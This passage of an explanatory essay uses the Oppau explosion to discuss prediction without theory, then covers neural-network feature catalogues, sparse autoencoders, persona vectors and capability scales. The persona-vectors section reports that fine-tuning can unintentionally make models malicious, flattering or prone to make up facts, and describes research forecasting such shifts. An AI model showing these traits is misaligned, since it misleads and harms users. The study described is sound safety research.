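| All blasting of the fertiliser at Oppau | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Shots in the silo after the new drying process began there | about 120 | 2.5% |
| Shots in the heap from the summer of 1921 | about 13 | 21% |

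The last figure comes from the exact formula, since the approximation 3/*n* is poor for so few trials. It also rests on the generous assumption that the thirteen shots were independent. If each shot had a 5 per cent chance of detonating the heap, thirteen in a row would still be safe about half the time.

The highest limit is more than a thousand times the lowest, though both apply to the same shot. No calculation can show which is right, because that depends on whether the new drying process changed the risk. After a change in the process, blasts of the old product may not count as tests of the new one, even if the new one is no more dangerous. If they do not, there is no upper limit below 100 per cent until someone tests the new product. A developer who retrains a neural network after running it safely 20,000 times has the same problem.

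Most of the safe shots were in fertiliser from the old process. Kristensen says people often misunderstand the disaster because they don't separate the shots fired before the process changed from those fired after. They imagine that BASF blasted the same material tens of thousands of times and was then unlucky. Hörcher notes that the explosion came at only the second blasting operation after the change, but is probably counting each clearing of the silo as one operation.

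### Seeing a change and knowing that it matters

BASF had introduced the new process to change its fertiliser, but it failed to notice that it was now blasting a different material from the one with the good record. The factory's routine analyses could not reveal this because they checked composition and moisture but not the physical properties that the new process had altered.

The factory's analyses were also an incomplete check on composition because, as Hörcher points out, they used average samples. The new process produced a fine dust, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the output, which settled around the edge of the silo and stayed there. An average sample would not have shown that this dust had a different composition from the rest. Hörcher thinks the dust exploded first and set off the main product, which had become able to explode because its physical state had changed. Kristensen considers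 the physical state perhaps the most important cause and thinks the question of composition may never be settled.

Even a chemist who had noticed every one of these differences would have had no theory indicating that the physical ones mattered. In 1921 experts believed that a material's chemical composition almost entirely determined whether it could explode. The experts who advised the German parliament's inquiry wrote that the influence of physical condition "was not generally known, even among experts".

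The workers did take care over the danger they understood. For three days in early September they tried a variation that left some of the explosive salt on the walls, and they carefully scraped it off. An earlier accident had killed 19 people in July 1921 at Kriewald, in what is now Poland, when workers used explosives to loosen a wagonload of the pure salt. BASF apparently heard of this only after its own disaster. Kristensen doubts that an earlier warning would have helped much, because the company's chemists already knew that the pure salt was dangerous and thought mixing it had removed the danger.

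According to BASF, Carl Bosch, who by then ran the company, told mourners four days after the explosion that there had been "no malpractice or sin of omission", though he could hardly have known that so soon. He also blamed "still unexplainable physical conditions of nature", which was closer to what investigators later found.

Noticing changes is not much use without some idea of which ones matter. During 1921 BASF also switched to a different brand of explosive, moved the drying into the silo and then rearranged it, and the region had its driest year in records going back to 1881. The investigators later tested variations in the explosive and concluded that they could not have been decisive, but nobody knew this beforehand. BASF could never have built up a useful record if it had started counting again after every change, but it would have kept relying on its 20,000 blasts if it had ignored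 them all.

### Would better testing have been enough?

Hörcher concludes that before a factory changes a process, its staff should find out how the change affects the material's hazardous properties. Chemical companies call this management of change, and it does not depend on a theory of explosions. By this standard, BASF should have tested the new product before anyone blasted it.

The investigators' next experiments partly support him. By 1922 German chemists had shown that the physical state of such mixtures affected whether they exploded. Their explanation, that the pressure wave stirred up loose salt and made it easier to set off, was wrong. In the 1940s the physicist Philip Bowden proposed a better one, that a shock creates tiny hot spots inside a material, from which an explosion can spread. Chemists had therefore found the danger by experiment some twenty years before anyone had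 a satisfactory theory of it.

But the investigators, unlike BASF's chemists, knew that the fertiliser had exploded and could look for whatever had changed shortly before. Even so, most of their tests suggested that it was safe. When they repeated BASF's original laboratory test, they got similar results. British investigators tested up to about 100 kilograms and concluded that the material could not sustain a detonation. In one experiment they prepared it in a way that they thought would make an explosion more likely, though it made one less likely. Official German guidelines of 1923 still stated that fertiliser made to the correct recipe "is no explosive".

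A BASF chemist testing the new product in January 1921 would probably have used the standard laboratory test, and the product would probably have passed. A more reliable trial would have been to build full-sized heaps with the new process and blast them in the usual way, far from anything valuable. A large mass can explode even when a small sample of the same material does not. Full-scale trials need no theory, since they reproduce all the conditions, including those that nobody knows to be important.

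But these tests would have been expensive. Bringing the upper limit on the risk down to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 shots without an accident, spread over many heaps to make them reasonably independent, and another change in the process could mean starting the tests again. Better testing might well have prevented the disaster, but BASF had little reason to pay for so much testing while its chemists believed that only composition mattered.

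An easier option was to stop blasting. Hörcher notes that using explosives to loosen the fertiliser has been forbidden since the disaster, and that additives now keep it from setting hard. He also recommends that no single fault should be able to release an extreme hazard. Bosch had followed a similar principle when he housed his first large ammonia tubes in concrete. At Oppau, the workers set off their charges inside a store of 4,500 tonnes, about 550 metres from the nearest houses of a town of 7,500 people.

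## Catalogues of the features that networks learn

In 2020 Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI sorted the first 1,056 neurons (individual units) of InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, into families. They cited Mendeleev to show that a classification can be useful before there is a theory to justify it, and asked whether there might be a periodic table of low-level visual features.

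They suspected that some of the families reflect real divisions in the network, but called others categories of convenience. Some neurons in the deepest layer they studied did not fit neatly into any category. They had examined a few neurons in great detail but spent only a few minutes on many others.

### Curve detectors and missing angles

Several of the families consist of one detector repeated at different angles. A curve detector, for example, is a neuron that becomes active when its patch of the image contains a curved line at a particular angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked these neurons in seven ways. When they rotated an image that strongly activated one detector, that detector gradually became less active and the next one in the family became more active. They also set the weights of a new detector by hand, using what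 they had learned from the originals, and it behaved much like them.

Together the detectors cover all 360 degrees, so a researcher can predict a missing one from the others. If she examines another network and finds curve detectors at every multiple of 45 degrees except 225, she can expect to find one at 225 in the same layer. She can also predict roughly what its weights will be, because the weights in this family rotate along with the curve. This is interpolation, with angle as the ordering variable. It is safer than most of Mendeleev's interpolations because photographs contain curves at every angle, which makes a full set of detectors useful. Angles also form a circle, so nobody has to extrapolate past the end of the series.

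But InceptionV1's curve family was already complete when Olah and colleagues described it, so they were summarising a pattern they had seen. A fair test of prediction would need a family with a gap in it.

### Detectors that nobody expected

Curve detectors were not very surprising, because neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. InceptionV1 also has a family of 15 neurons that the researchers did not expect. These neurons respond when one side of their patch of the image has a fine pattern, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, and the other side has a coarse or blurred one, such as an out-of-focus background. The researchers called them high-low frequency detectors, because spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is. Later layers use them mainly to find the boundaries of objects.

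*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) traces how the network builds these detectors from neurons in an earlier layer, some of which respond to fine textures and others to coarse ones. A detector has positive weights from the fine-texture neurons on one side of its patch and negative weights from them on the other. Its weights from the coarse-texture neurons have the opposite signs.

The researchers found similar families of detectors in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. When they analysed the detectors in several networks, they found the same two components. People studying an unfamiliar network of this type can therefore predict where the family will be and how its detectors will be wired.

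One family has a gap. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of objects, the researchers found candidate detectors for changes running down-up, up-down and left-right. They listed none for right-left, though one should exist under the family rule.

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and connect them in the same ways. In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for it "anecdotal" and noted that two neurons can be active on nearly the same images but detect different things, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies might. The later work on high-low frequency detectors is better evidence because it also compares how the neurons are connected. But all these networks have a similar design, and most of them learned from the same collection of photographs, so the features they share could belong to vision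 in general or only to this kind of network. An animal's brain would be a much more independent comparison.

### Two-part cells in the mouse

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that if artificial networks could predict an unknown feature that biologists then found, it would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". They added that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

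Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported cells with a similar preference. On the first day of each experiment, the researchers showed a mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict how strongly each neuron would respond to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after correcting for noise.

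For each neuron, the researchers used this model to design the image that should excite it most. They then generated 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible, while each was still predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the maximum response. The next day they showed these images to the same mouse. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, somewhat below the predicted minimum of 85 per cent.

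For many neurons, the 20 images matched in one part of the neuron's patch and differed in the other, where they looked like random crops of a single texture. To check this, Ding and colleagues built new images with a fixed pattern in one part and random crops of texture in the other. Real neurons responded 86 per cent as strongly to these as to the original varied images. When the texture filled the whole patch, they responded 31 per cent as strongly.

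In about 77 per cent of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the variable part also responded most strongly to a finer pattern than the fixed part did, and in about 5 per cent to a coarser one. The researchers then replaced the bird and the background in photographs of birds with stripes of various widths and angles. According to the model, 99 per cent of the neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. For 39 per cent of them, the boundary that produced the strongest response was one where only the width of the stripes changed.

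The division into two parts probably comes from the mouse and not from the model, because the responses of living neurons to the designed images support it and a different model design gave similar images. This needed checking because the model is a convolutional network, the type in which Olah and colleagues kept finding such detectors. The result with striped birds is less secure, since no mouse saw those images.

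It is harder to say whether this confirms a prediction. Ding and colleagues used a method that searches for whatever excites a neuron, rather than looking for high-low frequency detectors, and they draw the comparison with artificial networks only when discussing their results. They may well have known of the suggestion, since Olah and colleagues had thanked one of the 31 authors, Sophia Sanborn, in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience. But this was basically an independent discovery that turned out to match, as gallium was. That doesn't count against the match, because the suggestion was in print six years before the result and nobody could have adjusted it to fit the mouse data.

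The 2020 suggestion was vague. Mendeleev predicted gallium's atomic weight, density and oxide, while the suggestion did not specify a species, a brain area or a proportion of cells. The match is also loose. An artificial detector compares fine texture with coarse, whereas a mouse cell also requires a particular pattern in its fixed part and tolerates shifts in the other. OpenAI's catalogue also contains many families, so some resemblance to biology was likely eventually. The mouse result is some evidence for universality in early vision, but much weaker than the extremely strong evidence that Olah and colleagues had hoped for.

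### More features than neurons

Sorting neurons by feature works only if each neuron responds to a single feature. But one neuron deep in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that responds only to cars, and found that the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

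Two neurons can represent three features. The neurons' activations can be plotted as a point on a flat surface, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can be placed on it at 120 degrees to one another. If feature A is active with strength 1, reading along A's direction gives 1, and reading along B or C gives −0.5, which the network can cut off at zero. All three features are readable as long as only one is active at a time. If A and B are both active with strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore rarely causes errors for features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs' heads in a close-up photograph. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so features that are active together interfere much less.

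Language models seem to rely on this heavily, which makes their individual neurons hard to interpret. Researchers therefore look for directions, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here **x̂** is the reconstruction of the activations **x**, **b** is a constant, **d**₁ to **d**_F are the directions in the dictionary, each of length one, and *f*₁ to *f*_F are the strengths of the features, which are never negative. In the basic version, training reduces

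$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_F)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, so for any one piece of text most strengths end up at zero. Researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, and *F*, the size of the dictionary. The autoencoder is trained without labels for the features. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and labels it.

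Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method on a very small, one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

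Some of these features allow predictions about cases far from those used to find them. The autoencoders were trained only on text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also becomes active on photographs of the bridge. Another feature is active on computer code that adds numbers, including code that adds only by calling another function. When the researchers forced this feature to be active while the model read a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and described the function as returning a sum. Using a feature's label to predict the effect of such a change is a stricter test of the label than checking that it describes the passages it came from.

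### Which concepts get a feature

The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. They also examined what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using the names of the chemical elements as one test case. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had a feature, while obscure ones usually didn't.

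They repeated this with cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In every category, a concept was likely to have its own feature if its frequency in the text was above a threshold. This threshold was roughly the same across categories and depended on the number of live features. Many features in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

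| Size of dictionary | Dead features | Live features | One concept in this many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million |

The last column gives the rule of thumb that a concept has an even chance of having a feature when it makes up one in *n* tokens, where *n* is the number of live features. The measured threshold frequencies were slightly lower. *Scaling Monosemanticity* plots the chance of having a feature against frequency multiplied by *n*, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

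Templeton and colleagues found this rule after collecting the data, so its fit to the three dictionaries is accommodation rather than prediction. But the threshold was similar for all four categories, so someone who had measured it on foods could have used it to predict the results for the elements. Templeton and colleagues also extrapolate from the rule. They expect to need a dictionary with about a billion live features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, some 80 times as many features as their largest dictionary has.

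The rule predicts whether a feature will appear in a dictionary, not whether the model represents the concept. As the boroughs show, the model can have information that no single feature carries. It could represent New York City, for instance, by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State. The autoencoders were also trained on much the same mixture of text as Claude, so an element that was rare in one set of training data was generally rare in the other, and the researchers could not tell which rarity explained a missing feature.

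### The same network, different dictionaries

Chemists who analysed the same ore in different laboratories could expect to find the same elements. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked whether dictionaries are similarly reproducible. They trained pairs of autoencoders on one language model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then paired off the features of the two dictionaries to make the partners as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or were within about 45 degrees of each other. This is close for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always near 90 degrees apart.

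In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary had to do with fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

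Overlap increased with longer training but decreased as dictionaries grew. The decrease weakens the hope that a large enough dictionary would converge on the true list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, and that others may be equally good.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). Their eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, were incomplete. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

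The features could also be broken down into simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Training penalises the number and strength of active features, so it favours the nine, although they contain no information that the six lack. Larger dictionaries therefore list more combinations as single features, as if a table of chemical elements included compounds. Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

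Templeton and colleagues had seen features divide in another way. A single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, whereas enlarging Mendeleev's table did not split an element into several.

### How bad is the instability?

How much dictionaries disagree depends partly on how researchers train them. Paulo and Belrose mainly used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active. The older kind, which uses the penalty on total strength described above, was more consistent. They note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older kind, found more than 90 per cent of features shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust to the seed, though it compares only two seeds.

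The most detailed follow-up is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). For their main experiment they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were near the average. Most reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

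The unstable features matter less to the model. They are active on about 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. The word "substring" occurs in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while stable features more often concern phrases and groups of related meanings. From the description alone, GPT-5 predicted whether a feature was stable with 88 per cent accuracy. This is prediction from a classification in the old sense, since a feature's label in one dictionary is a good guide to whether the next dictionary will contain it.

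Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, although the unstable features don't recur individually, the region of activation space that they span does. This partly answers Paulo and Belrose, because it implies that different runs often find the same structure and divide it differently. But the region takes up around 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and knowing that a feature lies somewhere in it is little help in working out what the feature does.

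The researchers also found a way to make dictionaries more stable. They pooled the features from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and trained a new dictionary starting from them. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. All these figures come from a small model released in 2019. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, so 75 per cent is probably too much to expect for a current model.

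A feature is more trustworthy if it recurs across seeds and has the expected effect when somebody changes it. Good reconstruction and sensible labels are not enough on their own. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that other researchers got plausible explanations from autoencoders trained on networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

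### Looking for an ordering variable

Mendeleev used atomic weight to give every element a position, and the position indicated what a missing element would be like. No variable does this for all features. The angle works very well, but only within one family at a time, and it has no obvious equivalent for most features of language. Depth in the network narrows the search for visual features to a few layers.

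How often a concept appears in the text is the only variable that orders all the features in a language model's dictionary, and it predicts little beyond whether a feature is present. Even its link with stability is inconsistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are rarer. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine dictionaries shared the most active features, but that many unmatched features were also more active than the typical shared one. Two concepts that appear equally often, such as an obscure metal and an obscure vegetable, may have nothing else in common.

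Features with related meanings tend to lie near each other in a dictionary. The features nearest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Farther out are Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and beyond them tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye. A researcher can use a feature's neighbours to guess roughly what it is about if it has no label. But the space has thousands of dimensions and nearly all of it is empty, so an empty spot doesn't suggest that a feature is missing. In this respect the dictionaries are more like Howard's classification of clouds than Mendeleev's table, where gaps suggested undiscovered elements.

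### Forecasting a change of character

Researchers can also build a scale for a single property they choose. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built scales for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts. They wanted to forecast how fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, would change a model's character. These changes can be unintended. For example, a model trained on answers that contain mistakes in mathematics or medicine may become more malicious in general.

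To find the direction for malice, researchers instructed a model to be malicious, asked it a series of questions and recorded its activations. They then repeated the questions with the opposite instruction. They subtracted the average activations for harmless answers from the average for malicious ones to get a direction **v**, which they call a persona vector. The method requires only a description of the trait, not a dictionary of features.

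The forecast comes from the training examples, before any fine-tuning. For each prompt, the researchers compare the answer in the training set with the answer that the model would have given anyway, and measure how much farther along **v** the training answer lies. The average over *N* examples is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{train}} - \mathbf{a}_i^{\text{own}}\right)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

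where **a** stands for the activations on an answer. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because some prompts draw malicious-sounding text from any model, and training on what it would have written anyway should change it little.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Across many training sets, how far a model moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated with how strongly it showed the trait afterwards (between 0.76 and 0.97). Δ*P*, which they could calculate in advance, was also a good predictor. In real conversations between people and chatbots, training on the examples with the highest Δ*P* made a model show the trait more than training on a random selection did, even after another language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait.

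These are forecasts because the researchers had the number before they trained the model. Δ*P* also gives some idea of whether a change in the training data matters before anyone uses the new model, which is the kind of check BASF lacked at Oppau. However, the evidence covers only a few traits in fairly small models, and the traits tend to rise and fall together, so a high score on one may partly reflect another. The method also works only for traits that somebody has already named.

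## Scales of capability that predict success on new tasks

Researchers can order test items by demand level, a rating of how much of one ability an item requires, much as Mendeleev ordered elements by atomic weight. If a model usually succeeds at level 3 in logical reasoning and usually fails at level 5, a researcher can make a reasonable forecast about a new item at level 4. Researchers have done less well with a model's features, because no variable orders them well enough to describe a missing one.

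Most published results are cruder, since developers usually report a model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition problems in mathematics. A forecast based only on that score would be the same for the easiest problem as for the hardest. Intuition about difficulty doesn't help much either. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* points out that systems that handle advanced mathematics may struggle with a long game such as Pokémon.

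In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to predict success on individual items. They call their collection of rated items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

### Rating a question

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two cover how long an item takes and how unlikely it is that something similar has appeared in books or on the internet, both of which can make an item harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

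Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three sample items at every level. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues tied them to how many people could solve an item. At level *l*, a random group of 10ˡ people should have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who can solve it. By the rule of three, about 3 people in 1,000 can solve an item at level 3, and about 3 in 100,000 at level 5.

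The researchers relied on education statistics and their own judgement rather than giving the items to 100,000 people, and at least one of their examples doesn't fit. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test is asked where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds answer correctly, but only about 3 people in 10,000 should be able to answer a level 4 item.

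GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, more than a third of the items come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from law to physics. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items by hand and resolved their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good.

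GPT-4o rates an item's demands from its text, so a researcher can find the demand levels of a new item before testing any model on it. Similarly, a chemist could measure an element's atomic weight before knowing its place in the periodic table.

### A profile for each model

The researchers ran fifteen models on the whole test. Scores ranged from 10 per cent for Babbage-002, a small, old OpenAI model, to 84 per cent for OpenAI's o1. They then estimated each model's ability on each of the 18 scales.

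To measure a model's ability in natural science, the researchers compared its success rates on items with different levels of natural science demand. An item that needs little science can still be hard for another reason, so at level 3, for example, they kept only items with no other demand above 3. This left 3,785 items across all levels. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates and defined the model's ability as the demand level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3.

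Llama answered 62 per cent of those items correctly. If someone repeated the level 5 items 500 times, Llama's average would drop below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. This stability is an advantage over benchmark averages, which depend on the mixture of items.

In these profiles, larger models score higher on knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as o1, are better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although the finding about other minds rests on only about 300 items.

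The scales are less reliable at the top. The ratings stop at 5+, but some models have abilities above 5. An ability of 7 is largely an extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and gave this assumption as much weight as all the real data together.

### A medical question

The simplest way to make a forecast is to subtract the item's demand *d* from the model's ability *a*. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues convert the difference into a probability with the logistic function:

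$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

If a model's ability equals a task's demand, the probability of success is 50 per cent. Each extra level of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

One item, a medical question about a 58-year-old man, has a natural science demand of 4. Llama's ability on that scale is 4.3, which is 0.3 higher, so its chance of success would be 57 per cent if only natural science mattered. But the question also has a demand of 5 for applied science, which includes medicine, and lower ratings on the other scales. For simplicity, suppose that Llama's ability is 4.3 on every scale.

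| Demand level | Number of scales | Chance of meeting each demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 96% |
| 2 | 6 | 91% |
| 3 | 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 1 | 33% |

These 18 chances still have to become one forecast. If the demands are independent hurdles, and Llama must clear every one, we multiply the chances and get about 5 per cent. If only the hardest demand matters, the answer is 33 per cent. Zhou and colleagues use a kind of average:

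$$S = \left[\frac{1}{19}\left(p_1^{\,r} + p_2^{\,r} + \dots + p_{18}^{\,r} + g^{\,r}\right)\right]^{1/r}$$

Here *g* is the chance of guessing the answer. Of the three values of *r* tested, 0.25 best separated successes from failures. With *r* = 0.25 and *g* = 0, the forecast is 68 per cent. The high chances of success on the easy scales raise the forecast, even though the model probably lacks the medical knowledge.

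The three methods give 5, 33 and 68 per cent from the same ratings. A mechanistic theory would explain how a model's abilities combine when it answers a question. Without one, the researchers had to choose whichever formula fitted best.

### New items, new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues' main predictor is a random forest, which learns from data how the demands combine. It averages the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the logical demand is above 3. The researchers trained a separate forest for each model, using the 19 numbers for each item and whether the model had answered it correctly.

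They compared this predictor with two others that use the question's text instead of its rated demand levels. One is a random forest that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words. The other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each model whose success was being predicted, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop chip to train the forest that uses demand levels.

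The table shows two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

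| Test | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On new items, the fine-tuned Llama ranks successes and failures as well as the demand levels do, but the demand levels do better than Llama as the items become less familiar. The predictor that uses embeddings does slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned which words went with hard questions in the old benchmarks.

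Forecasts also worsened more for reasoning models on the new benchmarks. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but this appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC, not its accuracy, on new items from familiar tasks.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data. Their twenty benchmarks contain only some combinations of demands, and very few items are hard enough for the best models. They expect their predictor to do as well on new benchmarks as on new items once the data cover the combinations better. They also argue that errors in grading and rating make it look worse than it is. Both explanations are plausible, but the first is still a hypothesis.

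### How much the 18 scales add

The researchers also trained a simpler predictor, a random forest that used only GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.73 on new items, compared with 0.84 for the full set of ratings, and 0.70 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.75. (The supplement's captions for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped.) The detailed scales therefore help least on new benchmarks, where success is hardest to predict.

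A forest that used only length, unfamiliarity and unguessability reached 0.74 on new items, slightly better than the single difficulty rating, but dropped to 0.64 on new benchmarks. Much of the success on familiar benchmarks evidently comes from how people wrote the questions rather than from the abilities they test. Zhou and colleagues say this too, and recommend that benchmark designers control for these three features.

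GPT-4o both rated the items and took the test. If it rated items as demanding because it couldn't answer them, this could have made its own failures easy to predict. The researchers checked this by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate the items, and the results were almost the same. They also found almost no correlation, on average, between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters and its wrong answers.

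### One scale for models and benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which puts the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

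where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit a large table of scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that did.

The curve is much like the one in ADeLe, but Epoch calculates difficulty from the scores instead of from the questions. So nobody can put a new benchmark on this scale until models have tried it, and even then the first estimate may be poor. If every model scores close to zero, the scores give little idea of how far the benchmark is beyond them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

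Earlier researchers had also used a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities in tables of scores. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A few months later Ilić and Gignac found one. Zhou and colleagues think the answer changed because the second study used different models. They estimate each model's abilities from its own results alone, so adding another model to the study doesn't change the estimates for the rest. Ruan and colleagues took another approach, called observational scaling laws, and linked underlying capabilities to the computing power used in training. They could then predict the average score of a new model, provided it came from a family they had already studied.

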